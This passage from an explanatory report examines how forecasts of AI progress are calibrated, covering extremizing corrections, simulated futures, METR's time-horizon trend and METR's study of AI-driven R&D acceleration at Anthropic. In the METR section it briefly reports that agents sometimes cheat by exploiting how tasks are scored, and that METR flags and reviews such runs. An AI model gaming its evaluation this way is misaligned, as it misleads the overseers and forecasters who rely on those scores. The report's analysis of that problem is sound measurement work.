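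Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a remedy in 2010 called the beta-transformed linear pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes how it takes a weighted average of the forecasts and passes the result through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters determine how far the average moves. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged, while setting both to 2 raises an average of 80% to about 90%. Forecasters can estimate the weights and parameters together from past outcomes.

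Another remedy averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant *d*:

$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p=\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{logit}p_i.$$

For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 95%, the ordinary average is 75%. Averaging the log-odds gives 80%, because the 95% forecast counts for more, and multiplying the average log-odds by *d* = 1.73 raises that to 92%. Averaging log-odds isn't enough, since two forecasts of 80% still average to 80%. In the example with two clues, the right value of *d* is 2.

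But if both forecasters had received the same clue, the right value would be 1. Their shared 80% would already be correct, and extremizing it to 92% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.174. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether two forecasters who agree have separate evidence or have read the same article. AI experts follow many of the same papers and product releases, so their agreement probably justifies less extremizing than agreement among people with separate evidence.

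When a panel averages whole distributions, such as those for the arrival date of an AI milestone, the width of the result reflects the members' disagreement as well as their stated uncertainty. This makes the combined distribution too wide if the members are calibrated, but the extra width may correct for overconfidence if they are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022) therefore recommends narrowing the members' distributions before averaging if they are calibrated or underconfident, but not if they are overconfident.

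### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested these corrections on a language-model forecaster they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. OpenAI's o3 model works on each question ten times, choosing its own web searches in each run. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the runs, searches for evidence to settle them, and proposes a new probability. The system uses that probability only if the supervisor reports high confidence. Otherwise, it keeps the average of the ten runs. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling with *a* = 0 and *b* = √3, or about 1.73. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed this value of *b* in 2022, and Alur and colleagues adopted it to avoid fitting *b* to their test questions.

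They included this step because language models tend to hedge towards 50%, which they suspect comes from training on human feedback. For instance, when asked whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would stand for another month, the model lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The record stood, so scaling the forecast from 97% to 99.8% improves the Brier score, but only slightly. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

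The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and from datasets such as stock prices. All the forecasts used July 2024 as their starting point. One run, chosen at random for each question, had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. The researchers then compared several corrections:

| Correction | Set in advance | Fitted on the other 497 questions | Fitted on a different question set |
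|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Average log-odds, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight-line regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with the fixed value improved the score by 5.6%, but how much of that came from scaling alone is uncertain. This is because Alur and colleagues also give 0.1076 as the score of the full system, whose supervisor had already reduced the uncorrected score to 0.1125.

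The last two columns matter more for AI forecasting because they show how well a correction carries over to new kinds of questions. When the researchers fitted the corrections on a different question set, Platt scaling lost about half its gain, and isotonic regression, which can take almost any rising shape, lost nearly all its gain. Isotonic regression seems to have fitted peculiarities of its training questions. A single constant chosen in advance avoided this problem because it wasn't fitted to any questions.

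Leaked outcomes can make extremizing look better than it is. If a search result reveals an outcome, the model will be right more often than its cautious probability implies, and any correction that adds confidence will appear to work. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. In a worst-case check, they set every forecast that showed strong signs of leakage to 50%. This raised the Brier score by only 0.0007, so leaks probably don't explain the gain.

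The human panel was too cautious as well. ForecastBench had collected an average of eight answers per question from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median of their answers scored 0.1110, not significantly different from the AIA Forecaster's 0.1076. Alur and colleagues found that a *b* of 1.72, almost exactly √3, would have helped the superforecasters most. The best value for their own system was 2.27. They fitted both values to this set of questions, so neither shows what would work best on the next set.

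On a harder test, the system did worse than the people betting on prediction markets. It scored 0.126 on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, while the market prices scored 0.111. A blend that gave about one-third of the weight to the system and two-thirds to the price scored 0.106. The system's forecasts must have contained some information that the market prices lacked, and combining forecasts helps most in that situation. The questions came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so they represent at most 322 separate outcomes.

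### The same factor on another forecaster

A year later, another group that included researchers from Bridgewater applied the same factor to a different language model's forecasts and made them worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search to answer 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets, all released between May and July 2026. Scaling by √3 raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, with the two sets of questions weighted equally.

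One possible reason is random variation between runs. If a forecast contains noise with variance *s*² on top of a calibrated forecast with variance *v*, the slope of outcomes against forecasts is

$$\frac{v}{v+s^2},$$

which is below 1. A noisy forecast is too extreme, and extremizing amplifies the noise. Averaging ten runs divides *s*² by ten, so a forecaster should average first and extremize afterwards. Yuan and colleagues describe the forecasts they scaled as ensemble averages, but the average of ten runs scored 0.1417, not 0.1517, so they may have scaled single runs.

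GPT-5.1 may also have been less cautious than o3. Its instructions were to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, and they included a warning that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. Whatever the cause, a factor that worked for one model, prompt and question set might not work for another. Reforecasts of past weather can supply the missing record for an upgraded weather model, but old questions can't do this for a new language model because its training data may include the answers.

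Training the model on outcomes can reduce the need for a later correction. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a language model on 1,028 resolved events, with the Brier score of each forecast as its main reward. On 230 later events, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (These are multiple-choice questions, for which Brier scores run higher.) Ye and colleagues also show how a technical choice can miscalibrate the model. A common training method divides rewards by their standard deviation, which gives more weight to outcomes for which the scores vary less. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the scores vary half as much when it happens as when it doesn't. The training then pushes the model towards

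$$\frac{0.7/0.5}{0.7/0.5+0.3/1}\approx 82\%.$$

This is about as far as √3 would have moved a 70% forecast, but here the model's forecast pointed toward the right answer before the adjustment. Ye and colleagues left out the division.

### Futures sampled from a language model

A language model can also produce an ensemble. A researcher can have the model write 1,000 accounts of the next five years and count how many include a given event, instead of asking it for a probability. If AI takes over an AI company's coding in 700 of them, the raw estimate is 70%.

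That share measures how often the model writes about the event. It depends on the texts the model learned from, its later training and the wording of the prompt. A model might include a breakthrough because stories usually contain one, or leave out a long delay because nothing happens in it. Another model could include the event in 40% of its accounts, no matter how many it wrote.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) examined what makes a model's repeated runs differ when it forecasts the same event. They had a small OpenAI model forecast 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus about 30 times each, for 449 runs in total. Each run did its own web searches and ended with a probability. They then compared pairs of runs to find the factual questions to which the two gave different answers, such as how much a rival airline's bankruptcy should count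 in forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would fail.

For the Metaculus events, the number of distinct disagreements levelled off at about five per event, so further runs mostly repeated the same ones. In a second experiment, on basketball games, nine runs produced 28 disagreements per game, and the number was still rising. Asking the model beforehand what its runs would disagree about worked worse than matching the lists at random.

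An assumption shared by every run never shows up as a disagreement under this method. If all 30 runs contained the same mistaken assumption about Frontier's cash reserves, the spread among them would not reveal it, just as the spread of a weather ensemble does not reveal errors that all its members share. Only outcomes could reveal the mistake, and 15 outcomes are too few to measure calibration well.

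Removing impossible futures may do little to improve the probabilities. Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), in *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems*, trained a diffusion model, a neural network that builds its output by removing noise, to continue simulated histories of a network of linked services. They generated 512 futures from each of 450 starting points, repeated this with three random seeds, and removed the futures that broke the network's rules. To find the right probabilities, they ran the original simulator 256 times from each starting point.

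| Network | Futures that broke a rule | Calibration error before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 parts | 0.3% | 0.7414 | 0.7408 |
| 15 parts | 15.6% | 0.0707 | 0.0706 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the generated and correct probabilities, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups. In the smaller network, almost every future obeyed the rules, yet the probabilities were off by about 74 percentage points. A short identity explains why filtering could not help there. If *A* means that a future is admissible and *E* is the event,

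$$P(E\mid A)-P(E)=P(\text{not }A)\,\big[P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid\text{not }A)\big].$$

The bracket can't exceed 1 in size and only 0.3% of futures are inadmissible, so removing them changes the average probability by at most 0.3 points. In the larger network, filtering could have shifted the average by up to 15.6 points, but the calibration error barely changed.

Making a language model's forecasts logically consistent has a similarly limited effect. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and the model sometimes gave the larger margin the higher probability. Changing the answers just enough to remove all the contradictions improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own numbers also removed the contradictions but worsened the score by 4.0%.

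Yuan and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a set of related questions, which improved the score by 9.3%. When the model instead read ten runs on the same question, the score improved by 8.9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the additional reasoning, not from consistency across related questions.

A researcher could instead recalibrate the shares by having the language model write futures for many short-term questions, waiting for the outcomes, and fitting Platt scaling to the shares. Shares of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so they need an adjustment first, such as adding half a run to both the count of runs with the event and the count without it. An event that appears in none of 30 runs then gets 1.6%. The fitted curve would apply only to that model and prompt, and only if the futures it writes have the same biases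 for the next month as for the next decade.

### Simulated worlds with plenty of outcomes

Simulations can also supply the outcomes against which forecasts are scored. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had language models forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen between 30 and 210 turns later. The researchers then continued the game and scored the predictions, without having to wait for real-world events.

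They collected 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities such as the money in a treasury. Nine models they examined closely had average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Accuracy was generally lower for more distant forecasts, with average scores of 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the report was not the main cause of their errors.

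All these questions came from only 11 games, about 420 yes-or-no questions per game, and one war can affect many answers in the same game. If every pair of outcomes in a game had a correlation of 0.1, each game would provide about as much information as ten independent questions, and the whole set about as much as 108. Researchers can run more games cheaply. Lee and colleagues also suggest restarting the same game many times from turn 60, which would give a close estimate of each event's true probability instead of a single yes or no.

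Such a record could support almost any correction in this report, but the correction would be for forecasts about Freeciv, a game whose rules never change and whose computer players follow fixed strategies. Across 30 models, the correlation between rankings on these questions and on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions was 0.43, which suggests that the game tests some general forecasting skill. The correlation doesn't show that the models' calibration would carry over, because their ranking can stay the same while all of them become overconfident.

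### The record on AI questions

Far fewer forecasts about AI have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, asked a panel of experts what score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median answer was 14%, and the actual score was 33%. Respondents to the 2025 survey mentioned with the *AI 2027* grades overestimated the SWE-bench score and underestimated revenue.

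Two of these three forecasts were too low. All three depend on the same few companies, so they probably provide less evidence than three independent outcomes would. Even a forecaster who was equally likely to miss high or low would make three independent errors in the same direction a quarter of the time. There is some reason to suspect that panels expect too little progress, but three forecasts are too few to fit a correction.

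Tests of AI systems provide more outcomes for checking estimates if the aim is to fill gaps in existing results. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) hid 73 results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, one at a time, and had language models simulate panels of five experts with different backgrounds to estimate each hidden result from the rest. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

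The estimates depended heavily on the names of the AI systems that had taken the tests. When the researchers hid the names, the estimates on two of the benchmarks no longer rose with the true scores. On the largest benchmark, the worst errors came when the hidden system had beaten every system the panel could see. Forecasts of AI progress have both difficulties, because they usually concern a system that nobody has built and that people expect to outperform existing ones.

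Long-range AI forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes, but we can measure how much they have changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes several large revisions. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The forecast time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), based on Metaculus's definitions, fell from about 50 years to about five.

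Sarma and colleagues consider the signal stronger because several methods moved in the same direction. But the methods all responded to the same advances in AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The shift may also reflect a fault in the earlier forecasts. A calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast.

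This idea gives a way to test forecasts without waiting for the milestones. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance. Of the events whose probability later rises to 50%, half should happen. Only 10% of all the events happen, so at most 20% can rise to 50%. A panel that gave events a 10% chance and later raised 60% of them to 50% would have been too sceptical at the start. However, the test needs many milestones whose probabilities respond to different news, and the probabilities of AI milestones mostly move together.

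### From months to decades

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses, and they recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. Such tournaments would show whether a forecaster is calibrated over months or a few years. Good results wouldn't guarantee that the same forecaster's AGI dates are calibrated, because some errors that are almost invisible over a short period become dominant over a long one.

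Suppose a forecaster predicts the logarithm of some measure of AI capability. Each year brings an independent surprise with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster's estimate of the trend is also wrong by a constant amount each year, with a standard deviation of 0.3. After *h* years, the variance of the error is

$$h+0.09\,h^2.$$

One year ahead, the trend error increases the standard deviation by only 4%. If the forecaster has perfectly calibrated one-year intervals and widens them with the square root of the horizon, as independent surprises would require, the coverage of the 80% intervals changes as follows:

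| Years ahead | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 58% |

A long series of one-year forecasts could reveal the trend error, because the misses would tend to fall on the same side. But the correlation between one year's error and the next would be only about 8%, which is too weak to detect in a few dozen years.

The Freeciv forecasts are direct evidence that calibration can get worse at longer horizons. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of the treasury questions in which the share of outcomes below the forecasts' 10% quantiles rose to about half at the two longest horizons. A correction fitted to forecasts 30 turns ahead would not have accounted for that increase.

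Some long-range forecasts have held up well, including most of the old climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked. Those projections relied on physical relations that stayed the same. They show that forecasts over decades can be accurate, but not that a good record on short-term questions identifies who will make accurate long-range forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with human experts, including on sea-level rise as far ahead as 2300. The panels agreed with the experts on most quantities, but some of the largest differences were on long-range extrapolations.

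Forecasts of AGI dates also depend on how the milestone is defined and worded, a problem that short-term questions mostly avoid. ForecastBench questions have precise resolution criteria, while the two milestones in the survey of AI researchers sound almost alike but had medians 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same definition can move the answers by another 10 to 15 years. A forecaster's calibration on clearly worded questions does not establish which of these events an "AGI date" refers to.

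A correction borrowed from short-term questions can go wrong, as the factor of √3 shows. Applied to Davidson's cumulative probabilities, it would leave the median date for full automation at 2043 but cut the chance of arrival by mid-2029 from 10% to about 2%, and the chance of arrival after early 2070 from 20% to 8%. Extremizing would narrow the distribution because it assumes the forecaster was too cautious. Davidson and the IPCC's experts made the opposite adjustment to allow for errors in the models.

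## METR's time-horizon trend: how stable the data behind AI forecasts are

Forecasters can check the data they extrapolate from, even though nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Many of them start from METR's time horizon. METR has estimates for AI models going back to 2019, so forecasters can see how well the trend predicted later models. Since 2024, progress on this measure has sped up, and METR has revised its measurements several times.

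### From human task times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR contracts people skilled in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. For a task that takes people a time *t*, the chance of success is

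$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is *h*/4^(1/β).

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI spends on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

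The choice of success rate can change how fast progress looks. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released about three and a half months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had doubled since GPT-5 while the 80% horizon had barely moved, because the curve of success rate against task length had become flatter (β fell from about 0.8 to 0.6). Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

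Forecasters like METR's time horizon because it puts very different models on one scale. With ordinary benchmarks, AI systems soon solve nearly every task, and scores on the harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined 66 tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds with tasks on which experts can make progress for eight hours. A simulation needs a starting level, a growth rate and the level at which the milestone occurs. The time horizon supplies the first two, but forecasters have to guess the third, as they did for *AI 2027*.

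### A hindcast from February 2025

METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, so the trend predicts

$$60\times 2^{346/207}\approx 190\ \text{minutes}.$$

METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly two doublings more. The horizon had in fact doubled about every 97 days.

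Forecasters in early 2025 also had evidence for a faster trend. METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, although *METR Time Horizons* points out that this rested on only six data points. Lifland's median for *AI 2027* was 4.5 months, for the 80% horizon. Applied to the 50% horizon, these growth rates give:

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for February 2026 |
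|---|---|---|
| 207 days | All models since 2019 | 3.2 hours |
| 5 months | Slow end of METR's estimate for 2024 | 4.8 hours |
| 4.5 months | Lifland's median | 5.8 hours |
| 3 months | Fast end of METR's estimate for 2024 | 13.8 hours |
| – | Measured | 12.0 hours |

The six recent points were a better guide than the whole record, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. His doubling time for 2024 is longer than any in METR's range for that year. Weather forecasters can decide how much past data to use by testing many training windows, but AI forecasters have too little data to do this.

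The two horizons in the hindcast are not strictly comparable. The 60-minute figure comes from a table METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, so it can't explain a gap of nearly two doublings.

METR's January update also gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this trend predicts a horizon of 14.8 hours for Opus 4.6. A forecaster in February 2025 could not have made this apparently successful prediction, because METR calculated the doubling time using models released over most of the year that followed. A fairer test starts from Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes in the January table. From there, the trend predicts 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6. This is a genuine forecast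 and a fairly good one, but it covers only ten weeks and a single outcome.

### New measurements of old models

The January update introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of tasks that has more long tasks and drops some flawed ones. When METR (2026) re-estimated existing models on it, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold.

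METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. Its estimate of the doubling time for the whole series stayed within the old suite's confidence interval. But that interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks, so the result is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems.

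Re-estimating old models' time horizons keeps the series on one scale, but it also changes outcomes that forecasters may already have used. For example, a spring 2025 forecast that GPT-5 would have a horizon of 3.5 hours would have seemed much too high in August, when METR reported 2 hours 17 minutes, and about right after the January 2026 update.

The suite also has a ceiling. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, since a model that solves nearly every task leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. A forecaster whose median was 30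 hours can't tell from these figures whether it was too high or too low. Entering the result as exactly 16 hours would make progress appear to slow down because of the suite's limit.

Agents also complicate the estimates by sometimes cheating, passing a task by exploiting the way METR scores it. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people review them before deciding on the final scores. These decisions can change the horizon a lot when the curve is flat. With Opus 4.5's slope, the horizon doubles if the success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 60% and the odds of success on all other tasks rise by the same factor. Ten percentage points of disputed successes could therefore add as much to the horizon as about three months of progress at the recent pace.

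### Why progress sped up

None of these revisions is large enough to explain the whole speed-up since 2024, so AI development itself has probably changed. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the change to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it became a sizeable part, that spending could no longer grow much faster than total spending, so *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the 89-day trend was a temporary effect of one change in training.

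An overall trend can speed up even if no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Its growth eventually levels off at tenfold a year. The trend in the best AI models' performance could speed up in the same way when a company whose models improve faster takes the lead.

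### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important reason to expect a lasting change is that AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and records of AI use, and they held about 15 interviews.

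METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the result varied with the analysis, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds an earlier estimate from Anthropic's own documentation:

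| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The confidence interval covers noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give results as low as 1.1, well below that interval, so the choice of method adds to the statistical uncertainty. The figure is lower with all developers included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

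METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study. If that share applies to the logarithm of the pace, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecasts. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. A share of 50% would reduce the central figure to 1.4.

The evidence for how much AI contributed to the acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other non-AI causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that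 the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making employees more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already warned that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions.

METR also says its main estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months or if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

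Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His argument about competitors is reasonable, but a forecaster who uses the doubled pace is mostly relying on METR's judgement.

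Small differences in such estimates can have large consequences. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of the same report. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

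### From benchmark tasks to real work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon could be a poor guide to what AI does inside a company. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the times were new to each project. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

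Ramez Naam argues that this gap is enormous and growing. He compared benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. From the company data, he estimates an 80%-success horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* curve gives horizons more than 100 times as long.

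Some of this gap was predictable. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled contractors, which would leave gaps of about three- and fourfold unexplained. His benchmark figures are also extrapolations, because METR's suite could not measure the newest models.

Forecasters most need to know whether the gap is stable. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, real work would lag 20 months behind the benchmark, and a forecaster could correct for this by adding 20 months to each date. A growing gap has no such simple correction. Naam says the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

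OpenAI's own figures suggest that the answer depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed research tasks of two different lengths. A logistic curve drawn through the two rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
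| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam found, because the curve became flatter. Both are extrapolations from only two points per month, so the exact values mean little. But agents seem to be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. An AI company can benefit from such agents if its staff can easily spot the failures, but it can't yet leave the agents unsupervised.

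The mix of tasks may also have changed. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers may also give better agents harder tasks, which would hide real progress.

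METR has begun to test models on messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new measurements on longer, more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are probably closer to research than METR's older ones, but there isn't yet a record of results from which to estimate a trend.

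### A correction after the pace changes

The February 2025 hindcast was too low by about two doublings. An obvious correction is to add two doublings to the next one-year forecast from the 207-day trend, but this works only if the new pace continues:

| Pace over the next year | Actual doublings | Error of the 207-day forecast | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 207 days | 1.8 | None | 2.0 too high |
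| Stays at 97 days | 3.8 | 2.0 too low | None |
| Doubles again, to 48 days | 7.6 | 5.8 too low | 3.8 too low |

An outdated trend also makes the stated intervals unreliable. Suppose the errors of one-year forecasts from the old trend used to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so that 80% intervals extended 0.64 doublings either side of the forecast. Once the forecasts are two doublings too low, those intervals cover fewer than 1% of outcomes. Because the forecasts look a year ahead, online conformal prediction would have no miss to correct for until a year had passed.

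Statisticians can test for a change in pace by fitting a line with a bend in it:

$$\log_2 H_t=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)+\text{error}.$$

Here *H* is the time horizon, *b* is the number of doublings a year before the date τ, and *b* + *c* is the number afterwards. If *c* is clearly above zero, progress sped up. When the analyst knows τ in advance, the usual threshold is about two standard errors from zero. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best one will often find an apparent bend in a straight trend, so the threshold has to be higher. It is about three standard errors in a standard test for one coefficient with an unknown break date.

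Different measures of AI progress also suggest different dates for when progress sped up. METR's time horizon began growing faster around 2024, and AECI around October 2025. OpenAI has published a third series, based on how well its models predict unseen text after initial training alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that this pattern is a measurement artefact.

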